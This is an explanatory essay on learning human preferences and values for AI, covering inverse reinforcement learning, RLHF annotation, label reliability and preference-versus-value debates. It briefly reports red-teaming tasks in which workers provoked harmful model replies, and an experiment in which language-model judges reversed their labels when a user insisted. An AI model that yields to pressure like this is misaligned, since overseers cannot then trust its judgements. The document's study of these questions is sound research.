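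When researchers can't change the surroundings, they often assume they know the reward for one action in each state. For example, economists who studied readers of serialised fiction assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of zero. If we likewise assume that the tram and the walk have a reward of zero for Mina, we will conclude that the ferry ride has a reward of 1. If she actually likes the walk, this model will fit her past trips perfectly but mispredict what she does when the stop moves.

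### Three explanations of the same commuter

So far we have assumed that Mina is good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain a person's behaviour by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases.

Suppose Mina takes the ferry on dry evenings and the tram on wet ones, and that the ferry's reward now covers the whole journey. At least three pairs of planner and reward explain her choices.

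| | Rational | Anti-rational | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Takes the option with the highest reward | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Takes the ferry if dry and the tram if wet, whatever the rewards |
| Reward when dry | Ferry 2, tram 1 | Ferry −2, tram −1 | Ferry 0, tram 0 |
| Reward when wet | Ferry 0, tram 1 | Ferry 0, tram −1 | Ferry 0, tram 0 |

The second pair describes someone like Rubinstein and Salant's man who always does what he least wants. Which pair is right matters if a programmer builds an assistant to increase Mina's reward. On a dry evening, the assistant should book the ferry if the first pair is right and the tram if the second is. If the third is right, it doesn't matter what the assistant books.

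Moving the ferry stop can't distinguish the first two pairs, because choosing the lowest of the negated rewards always gives the same result as choosing the highest of the original ones. Nor can we reject the odder pairs for being needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Turning the rational pair into the anti-rational one only requires reversing two signs, so their programs have nearly the same length.

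The habit pair is about as simple as an explanation of Mina's behaviour can be, because it is just her policy with a reward of zero attached. No pair that fits her behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself, since adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the explanation people would consider correct is more complicated than this, because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. What people count as irrational also varies between cultures, and even with the order in which they are asked questions. A reasonable explanation would therefore contain much information that isn't in the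 behaviour.

They acknowledge that this second part is a conjecture. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct explanation is a single character long. But even if the conjecture is false, we could not use simplicity to determine whether Mina wants what she chooses or the opposite.

They propose adding what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody wants. If Mina looks disappointed when the company cancels the ferry, we conclude that she wanted to take it. This conclusion is sensible, but it assumes that people are disappointed when they don't get what they want rather than when they do.

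We might also look at how someone reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, and Bob could beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards. She may stay in because she wants his money and concludes from the odds that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and conclude from his confidence that he has the pair. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided we knew what its variables stood for. That is much harder to find out in a brain.

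Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that researchers who want to learn people's biases along with their preferences must assume some limit on the kinds of error people can make. They suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. This would exclude the anti-rational Mina, but an economist who admits only choices as evidence has no grounds for the assumption.

### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

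In practice, researchers pick a planner, usually a perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational one, and hope it is close enough to how the person actually chooses. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward is wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded that a very mild error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

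The logit rule illustrates how this could happen. If Mina takes the ferry 9,999 times out of 10,000, the estimated gap in reward is ln 9,999, or about 9.2. If occasional slips unrelated to her preferences lower that rate to 99 percent, the estimate falls to about 4.6, although her behaviour has changed by less than one percentage point.

A wrong model can also lead IRL to infer a desire where there was only an oversight. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends not to notice ice, then fitted a standard IRL model that could explain the driver's route only by noise, impatience or an extra reward for driving on ice. Even the best fit was poor. The simulated driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, whereas the fitted policy mostly crossed only the first and sometimes failed to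 reach the destination.

Banerjee and colleagues did better by assuming that they knew the reward and inferring what each driver tended to overlook. With 1,000 simulated drivers, they recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but biases about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers pay attention to parked cars whatever their bias. The method also worked in scenes from real traffic recordings, with about 12 minutes of driving per driver, but those drivers were simulated too. The researchers left the problem of inferring rewards and biases together for future work.

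Other recent projects also hold part of the problem fixed. *MA-UITD* (2026) estimates what several interacting agents expect and then infers each one's reward given those expectations, but does not yet infer the two jointly. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) infers the limits on people's planning instead of their rewards. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) comes closer to a joint method. A robot's teacher demonstrates a task without guidance, then again after the robot directs her attention to features she may have neglected. The method fits one reward to both sets of demonstrations but lets her attention differ between them. This should keep her from seeming indifferent to something she overlooked, provided that what she wants stays the same.

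According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), an agent's beliefs about how the world works can also be only partly identified from its behaviour.

### Corrections and off switches as choices

People also show what they want from a robot by comparing two of its movements, pushing its arm or turning it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose to treat all of these as choices, even when the person doesn't think of them that way. The person is more likely to choose a behaviour if its outcome has a higher reward. Once a researcher has specified the alternatives, she can apply the same rule to every kind of evidence.

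| Behaviour | What the person chose | What she could have chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The movement she showed | Any other movement she could have shown |
| Comparison | The movement she picked | The other movement |
| Correction | The movement after her push | The movement without a push, or after a different one |
| Switching off | The robot stops | The robot carries on |

Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds that someone pushes the robot's arm away from a vase rather than leaving it alone depend on how much more reward the new path has than the old one. A push and a comparison can therefore both count as evidence about the same reward function.

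The difficulty is specifying the alternatives. Someone who turns a robot off because she can't hear the telephone is choosing quiet, and may have no complaint about how the robot was working. The researcher has to describe the options as the person sees them, as Thoma requires of economists. Someone who bumps into a robot's arm by accident hasn't chosen anything, but a program that treats every push as a correction will infer that she disliked its path.

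### Summary, disposition or evaluation

Treating the inferred reward as a summary of Mina's choices requires the fewest assumptions. As long as she sometimes takes each available action, the logarithms of how often she takes each one will fit her choices as a reward. But they contain no more information than the frequencies, so they give us no basis for predicting what she will do when the ferry stop moves.

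If the reward describes a disposition, it should also predict what Mina does after the move. To make that prediction, we have to assume that something lasting in her explains her choices in both situations, and that we are right about her beliefs and planning. Researchers can test such assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite economists who fitted models to the control group in a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. Treating the reward as a disposition also avoids much of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Since the rational and anti-rational explanations imply the same choices everywhere, they describe the same disposition, and we don't have to decide between them.

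If the reward is supposed to be Mina's evaluation of her options, we need a view about which of her choices are mistakes. This can be hard to judge, as with Karl the smoker. He may plan well and have a reward that includes relief from craving, or his reward may be for health and his planning may fail whenever he has a craving. Either explanation can predict that he smokes and that he would take a pill to end the craving.

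Hausman's total rankings include cravings, which supports the first explanation. His axiom of choice determination also rules out anti-rational planners. But an assistant built to maximise the resulting reward would keep Karl supplied with cigarettes if it had no pill to offer.

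## What human feedback labels express

Researchers who train chatbots pay annotators to compare outputs, and seldom infer what people want by watching how they live. They treat each comparison label, a record that one of two outputs is better, as evidence of a reward. Suppose Dana, an annotator, reads two replies to a user who wants to get rid of a wasps' nest in his loft. Reply A explains how to do it with petrol. Reply B explains why that is dangerous and how to find a pest controller. Dana marks B as better. She may think B is better, she may have picked the reply she would want if it were her loft, or she may have applied her employer's rules, whether or not she agrees with them.

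### From comparisons to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows written requests. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
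2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs. A ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons. The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any reply to a prompt a score.
3. The language model replied to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the replies, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

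The second step uses the logit rule, or Bradley–Terry model, with the replies' scores in place of utilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. If 75 percent of labels favour one reply, the fitted gap between the two scores is 1.1, the same as the utility gap for the commuter who usually took the tram.

In the third step, the algorithm tries to maximise the average of

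r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)).

Here r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives that reply, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gave that reply after the first step. The second term discourages large departures from π₀. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02.

With such a small β, a modest majority among annotators can have a large effect on the model's replies. The quantity is greatest when the odds of one reply over another equal their original odds multiplied by exp(gap/β). For a gap of 1.1, the exponent is 55, so a model that reached this optimum would almost never give the reply that a quarter of the labels favoured. Real training may not reach the optimum, but it pushes the model towards it.

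### Applying instructions

Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors labeling their training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They had prioritized helpfulness in training because teaching a model when to refuse involved difficult design decisions, which they left for later work.

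Under the training instructions, Dana should mark A as better if petrol would work, but under the evaluation instructions she should mark B. Unless her opinion of the replies changes with the instructions, at most one of these labels can match it. An economist could still say that she prefers marking B to marking A when the instructions favour B, because her employer pays her to follow them. She does have that preference on both the choice reading and Hausman's account, but it is a preference between labels, not between replies.

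The evaluation instructions, however, required contractors to follow rules in clear cases and to make something like a personal choice in close ones. Contractors could rank an output first if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something high-stakes such as medical advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help them.

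The instructions given to contractors can also affect how the finished model behaves. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length when a question had a fairly clear answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. They acknowledge that they aligned the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors', since they wrote the instructions and decided unclear cases in a shared chat room.

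Anthropic gave its annotators much less direction. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful. A worker asked the model for help with a task of her choice, saw two replies and picked one to continue the conversation. Because the rest of her chat followed from that reply, her label was closer to a choice for herself than the InstructGPT contractors' rankings of replies to other people's prompts were.

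Even these labels make sense only to someone who knows the task. In a second task, red-teaming, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more* harmful of the two. To train a harmless model, researchers have to treat the chosen reply as the worse one. Anyone who inferred a worker's preferences from her choices would get them backwards, as would an economist who did the same with Rubinstein and Salant's example of a man who always chooses what he least wants.

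Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on about 63 percent of comparisons, where chance would give 50 percent. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Leaving the terms open may have contributed to this gap, but the tasks also differed. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Even if each has a settled opinion and applies it consistently, a reward model that combines their labels mixes answers to three different questions.

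Laboratories can also have another AI system make the comparison. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers kept human labels for helpfulness but trained for harmlessness with feedback from an AI guided by written principles. By 2026, according to Ghafouri and colleagues, AI judges were increasingly replacing human evaluators. Labels of this kind don't record an annotator's own evaluation or choice. People's opinions affect them earlier, when someone writes the principles or checks the judge against human labels. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never thought about, and may respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users".

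### Choosing an outcome or grading a performance

Before researchers applied RLHF to language models, they used it to train simulated robots and programs that play video games. Annotators compared short clips of behaviour, and researchers usually assumed that annotators favoured the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed that annotators instead respond to regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

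Suppose a robot has to leave a building, each step costs it 1, and it starts five steps from the door. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in the other it takes two steps away. If V is the most reward the robot can still earn from a given position, then, when actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)).

| | Towards the door | Away from the door |
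|---|---|---|
| V(start) | −5 | −5 |
| Sum of rewards | −2 | −2 |
| V(end) | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

If annotators judge by the sum of rewards, they should split evenly between the clips. If they judge by regret, the logit rule predicts that 98 percent of labels will favour the first clip. Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons of clips from a simple grid-based game, and regret predicted them better than summed reward did. Policies trained on the assumption that labels reflect regret also tended to perform better. A small game favours the regret model, which assumes that annotators can recognise good play.

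The failure of summed reward shows that annotators consider more than the rewards in the clip, but it does not show whether they are grading how well the robot acted or choosing what they would want for themselves. Someone choosing for herself would also look ahead, and would not want to end up seven steps from the door. To separate the two, we need clips with different starting points. Suppose one robot starts two steps from the door and walks out, while another starts ten steps away and takes two steps towards it. Both have zero regret, so someone grading them should be indifferent, while someone choosing which robot's situation to be in would take the first.

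A bad decision can have a good outcome through luck, as in a clip where someone buys a lottery ticket and wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the outcome or the decision, depending on their training and on how researchers ask the question.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studies three ways to steer people towards the preference model that researchers assume: giving them information about the rewards, training them to follow the model, and rewording the question. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites this work as evidence that simple changes in wording or display shift annotators' preferences. Such steering is useful when researchers cannot find a model that fits people's answers, because they can bring the answers into line with the model they have. But if annotators adopt the standard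 the researchers teach them, their labels again result partly from following instructions.

Researchers who assume the wrong standard will misread the labels. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people respond to regret but researchers fit summed rewards. The fitted numbers then measure how much worse each action is than the best one. For the robot, they are 0 for a step towards the door and −2 for a step away. A robot that maximises them will still reach the door. But if a second, nearer door opens behind it, it will keep heading for the old one, whereas the true reward of −1 per step would lead it to the new one. The same problem arose in Mina's commute when the ferry stop moved.

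Regret and summed reward predict the same labels for InstructGPT, because both replies start from the same prompt and nothing follows them. The distinction can matter in a longer conversation. If a user describes a problem vaguely, a clarifying question doesn't help him immediately but may lead to a much better reply later. If a worker picks the question for that reason, a reward model that scores the question as valuable in itself could lead the chatbot to ask too many questions.

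### Whether annotators have the opinions they record

So far we have assumed that Dana has some opinion about the replies or the rules. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often have none, or form one only when asked. They distinguish four types of response and illustrate them with examples from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. In each example, one person scored the same reply more than once.

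| Type | What lies behind the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | Carelessness or confusion about the task | A reply that only repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real opinion, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply that agrees with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

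They found 44 cases in which someone gave the same reply scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions can't be generalised to all labels, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. They also classified the cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have an opinion about such content. The finding that all the inconsistent scores for greetings were non-attitudes is therefore due in large part to the method.

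RLHF also usually relies on comparisons, which may be more consistent than scores. The person who gave the greeting 10, 50 and 100 might have rated it better than an insult every time. The experiments on preference reversals showed that people can respond differently when they choose between things than when they assign numbers to them.

In the second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to be the same request in different words. In 17 percent of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. This is good evidence that wording sways some annotators, although it rests on three pairs that a single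 researcher judged equivalent.

They found that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they compared how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as harm to children, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. They then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt. Panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11.

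The 18.6 percent figure seems to come from adding these together, since 28 is about that share of 150. Filtering out the inconsistent half accounts for only 17 of the 28, or 11 percent of the 150. Li and colleagues also chose mostly borderline prompts, where a small shift in the ratings can reverse the majority, so we should expect fewer reversals in ordinary data.

A more basic problem is that the measure of inconsistency doesn't test whether annotators give the same answer when asked the same question twice. A careful annotator may give a low rating to a parent's question about how abusers approach children online, and a high rating to an abuser's request for advice. She looks inconsistent because her ratings vary within the theme, while someone who gives a high rating to anything that mentions children looks consistent. The filter may therefore remove some of the most discerning annotators,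 and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether using it would improve a reward model.

Wu tested annotators using the choice blindness method that Johansson and colleagues had used with photographs. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset. After four of these comparisons, the page that asked workers to explain their choice showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Workers failed to report the swap in 91 percent of these 200 trials. One worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the worker praised the rejected reply as specific and accurate, although it contained the false claim that Lucifer is a planet.

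Such full reversals, in which the participant's reasons matched the swapped reply, occurred in only 42 of the 200 trials. In 69 trials the reasons matched the reply the participant had chosen, and in 71 they were too vague to match either. The swap also came after participants had made their choices, so it did not corrupt any label. The second page showed only one reply and did not indicate whether it had been on the left or the right, so participants had to notice the swap from memory of an unfamiliar text. The experiment shows that annotators' written reasons are poor evidence of why they chose a reply, but it is less informative about whether they had a reason when they chose.

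Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, which is more direct evidence about those labels. Some of this disagreement may have arisen because Wu asked which reply was better, while Anthropic's workers had judged helpfulness in one task and harmfulness in the other.

Even a firm opinion can rest on a false belief. Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. The workers presumably wanted working links, just as Sam wanted avocado cream when he ate the wasabi, so the argument from belief applies to labels too. A reward model trained on such labels may give high scores to replies that merely look well sourced.

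AI judges have weaknesses too. Wu had 15 language models compare replies, then calmly told each model that it had picked the reply it had actually rejected. Nine models corrected the error almost every time, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent of trials. When Wu instead insisted that the rejected reply was much better, the typical model switched about 91 percent of the time. A laboratory has no reason to argue with its judge this way, but the result shows how much a judge's label can depend on the text around the two replies.

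### Whether averaging or a better noise model is enough

A defender of RLHF can reply that labels don't have to be perfect, because random errors cancel out. Suppose 75 percent of annotators favour reply B, but a fifth of labels are reversed by accident. B's share falls to 65 percent and the fitted reward gap falls from 1.1 to 0.6, but B still gets the higher reward.

InstructGPT's success supports this reply. In 85 percent of comparisons, contractors preferred its outputs to GPT-3's, and contractors who had produced no training labels did so at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the labels of four groups at a time. These models predicted 72 percent of the labels from contractors in the training groups and 70 percent of those from the remaining group. The labels must therefore express something the annotators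 share, which could be a view of what makes a good reply or an understanding of the job.

Averaging does not help with errors that annotators share, such as trusting broken links. It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's dataset before training reward models on them. Reversing 30 percent at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points. The models learned almost nothing when Wu instead reversed the 30 percent of pairs whose replies were closest in score. Reversing the 30 percent that were furthest apart did much less damage. We would expect annotators to be least sure about the close pairs. But the experiment overstates the harm that indecision would do, because Wu reversed every label in that group, while an annotator with no opinion who picked at random would still be right about half the time.

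A more sophisticated reply is that researchers can model the noise better, for example by estimating each annotator's reliability and each pair's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but object that the four types of response call for different remedies. Researchers should discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the task where it confuses people, but they cannot determine which remedy is needed from a single measure of noise.

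A statistician could answer by building a model with a separate category for each type. But one label from one person fits every category, and at OpenAI most comparisons had a label from only one contractor. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5 to 8 percent of items twice, which would add roughly that much to the cost, and rewording some of the others. If Dana marks B as better both times, even with the replies reordered and the question reworded, she probably isn't answering at random. But she would be just as consistent if she were only applying her employer's rules. To test this, researchers would have to show her the same two replies under different instructions and see whether her label changes.

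## Whether learning preferences amounts to learning human values

If Dana's label stayed the same through every change of wording, order and instructions, researchers could conclude that she thinks reply B is better, but they still wouldn't know what she cares about that makes it better. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system needs to know what people care about, or whether enough information about their preferences would tell it all it needs to know about their values.

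### Russell's case for preferences

Stuart Russell, who set out the IRL problem with Andrew Ng, defines preferences so broadly that they cover everything a person cares about. In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, he says he uses "value" as a technical term for the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, and to treat those predictions as uncertain. He would rather speak of preferences than values, because people who hear "values" think he wants to install a moral code in machines.

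*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes people's objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery gives each possible future a probability. These preferences resemble Hausman's idealised ranking of complete states of the world. Nora can rank a future in which she refuses to help sell cigarettes above one in which she helps and is richer. Anything she cares about should make some futures better or worse in her eyes, so Russell's description covers her principles too.

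Russell also counts commands, requests, inaction and even social structures as evidence of preferences, in addition to choices. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off, since someone who reaches for the switch probably doesn't want what it is doing.

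He acknowledges several open problems. People's actions don't always reflect their preferences, so a machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. Preferences also change, and it is unclear whether a machine should serve those a person had in 2022 or those they will have in 2035.

Defenders of preference models can also point to the models' practical success. For example, contractors strongly preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's. Some researchers think AI developers can make systems safe without a theory of values. In a 2023 paper quoted in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), Burns and colleagues wrote "No need to solve human values". They assumed that developers could align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe before anyone had answered the philosophical questions.

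### Predicting, ranking and valuing

When researchers say that a model has learned human preferences, they could be making any of the three claims in the table, which are listed from easiest to hardest to establish.

| Claim about the model | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| It predicts people's labels or choices | Accurate predictions for new people and new options |
| It recovers a ranking that people hold | The same ranking under different wordings, instructions and methods, and accurate predictions when circumstances change |
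| It captures what people value | The ability to tell what people care about from cravings, habits and social pressure, and to handle new situations in ways they endorse on reflection |

A shop's model might predict when Karl buys cigarettes. A better model might also recover his full preference ranking and show that he would take a pill to end the craving. But that ranking wouldn't show that Karl disapproves of his smoking. To learn that, researchers would need to know what he regrets and what he treats as a reason to stop.

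There is good evidence that reward models predict labels, since OpenAI's models predicted the labels of contractors outside their training data almost as well as those of contractors in it. The evidence that they recover an evaluative ranking is much weaker, because labels depend on instructions and wording, and behaviour is usually compatible with many reward functions. Smart and colleagues note that InstructGPT's developers did not claim to have captured human values in general.

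*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible goals of alignment, which are instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. An assistant that orders cigarettes when Karl asks for them follows his instructions and his revealed preferences, but probably does not serve his interests.

Even under Russell's broad definition, a machine needs evidence about values. If Karl's preferences are whatever ranking leads him to act, they include his craving. If they are about the life he would prefer on reflection, they may exclude it, but then the machine needs a standard for good reflection. Karl's behaviour can be evidence of what he would conclude under a given standard, but not of which standard to use.

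### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the approach they oppose "preferentist". Their basic objection is that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a preference ordering records the result of someone's thinking but not the thinking that led to it. "Preferable" is a thin concept, meaning only that one thing is better than another, whereas "healthy", "funny" and "honest" are thick concepts, which also describe the thing they evaluate.

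Dana may have marked B as better for the wasps' nest because petrol is dangerous or because she thinks people should leave pests to professionals, and her label doesn't show which. If the next user asks how to get rid of ants with a harmless home remedy, the first reason supports explaining how, while the second supports referring him to a pest controller.

More labels might separate the two reasons if the model includes danger and professional help as features, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that many values are not simple features of an option. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person is trying to do. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps: a person evaluates the options under several concepts, weighs those evaluations against one another where she can, and then decides. This is a plausible account of careful decisions, but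 it makes values harder to infer from behaviour, because different evaluations and weights can lead to the same choice. They propose narrowing down the possibilities by using what language models have learned about the meanings of value words.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that using a scalar reward, which gives each option a single number, means assuming that people can always trade their values off against each other. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Like Lena with her two careers, she may think that neither option is better but also that they are not equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scalar rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh cost against quality or time against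 comfort.

Gardels raised a similar worry, that people's values are too diverse to reduce to one set. Russell replied that a machine that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would reflect Chinese people's values in decisions that affected only them, and Americans' values in decisions that affected only Americans. This answers the fear that one culture's values will govern everybody, but it doesn't help the would-be emigrant, because Russell still gives each person a single scale of utility. The machine would also have to compare different people's scales, which Russell lists as an unsolved problem.

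Another of their objections applies to most IRL but not to Russell's definition. A reward function that scores one action at a time cannot represent the value of keeping a promise unless its description of the situation includes the promise. Preferences over complete futures avoid this problem because a complete future includes everything that led up to each action. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such preferences are too flexible to infer without further assumptions. For example, a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly what a person did and 0 to everything else fits any behaviour.

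Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' remaining objection is that researchers misread annotators' labels. Annotators usually judge whether a reply is good of its kind, for example whether it is harmless, but researchers treat the label as the annotator's preference all things considered. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write out copyrighted stories, yet still think, once they consider the writers, that nobody should offer one. The objection is well supported, since OpenAI's contractors had to apply different priorities in training and in evaluation. But it applies more to the usual description of RLHF than to the method, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say already works for teaching machines standards such as harmlessness.

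### Norms for roles and thicker models of value

They therefore propose to align each AI system with norms suited to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate. A good assistant, for example, would not assume it knows what the user wants. It would give Lena information about both careers without pretending to know which is better. It would let her values change without manipulating them, and it would refuse to help her harm others.

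This proposal still requires learning values, because a good assistant has to understand what its user cares about. Researchers would also have to collect people's judgements about good assistance, and those judgements can be as careless or as sensitive to wording as any other labels. People may disagree about the norms, too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers can use norms that people *would* agree to, and that groups can run separate systems if those systems hardly affect outsiders. But predicting what people would agree to is no easier than predicting what they would choose. Their better reply is that people can agree on a few limits, such as minimal safety standards, without agreeing on how to rank every outcome. Developers could then make an assistant safer without first showing that it has learned anyone's values.

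Two of the same researchers contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes "thick models of value" that restrict what can count as a value. One possible rule is that a value must be part of living well and not just a means to something else, which would exclude acquiring wealth. Edelman and colleagues think such restrictions are necessary because a preference ordering looks the same whether someone puts her career first out of ambition or under social pressure. They also object to written principles with no further structure. The instruction to "be helpful", for example, doesn't settle whether a chatbot should give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts.

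Their main example is a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people began with answers such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" but, after reflection, mentioned considerations such as whether she could consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph to find the values that people considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

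People can consider a process fair even if it misdescribes what they value. The interview may also have produced some of the values it recorded, just as asking for a price can produce a preference between bets. Edelman and colleagues raise a similar concern about written prompts, since users may simply accept what a model suggests. Some religious participants might say that following the Bible *is* what they value, and that an interviewer who looks for something behind it has misunderstood them. The restrictions are therefore less neutral than the "grammar" Edelman and colleagues compare them to. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

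Smart and colleagues examined how value alignment researchers use the word "values". Of the 94 papers they read, 79 percent neither defined nor described values, and 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for values. They recommend learning from anthropologists such as David Graeber, who described value as the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in forms their society recognises. Under this approach, researchers should ask what a value means to a particular group in a particular situation.

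The figures probably overstate the whole field's reliance on preferences, because the sample consists of papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential works on training AI with human feedback. Some of the classifications are also unreliable. Pairs of readers agreed only 53 percent of the time on whether a paper treated values as thick or thin, but they agreed 86 percent of the time on whether it treated them as preferences or principles.

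Smart and colleagues go too far when they argue that researchers who optimise preferences must believe that values are static and reducible to a single quantity. A researcher can use a reward model, as many economists use utility functions, without believing that people's minds contain such a thing. The criticism is fair when researchers also say that the model has learned human values. But Smart and colleagues do not yet offer a method for building a system that learns values in the anthropologist's sense, or evidence that such a system would work better.

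### Clicks, replies and stated wishes

Social media companies rank posts by predicting what users will do, so researchers can compare what a system learned from behaviour with what the same users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues made this comparison with 806 Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

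The table shows how the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

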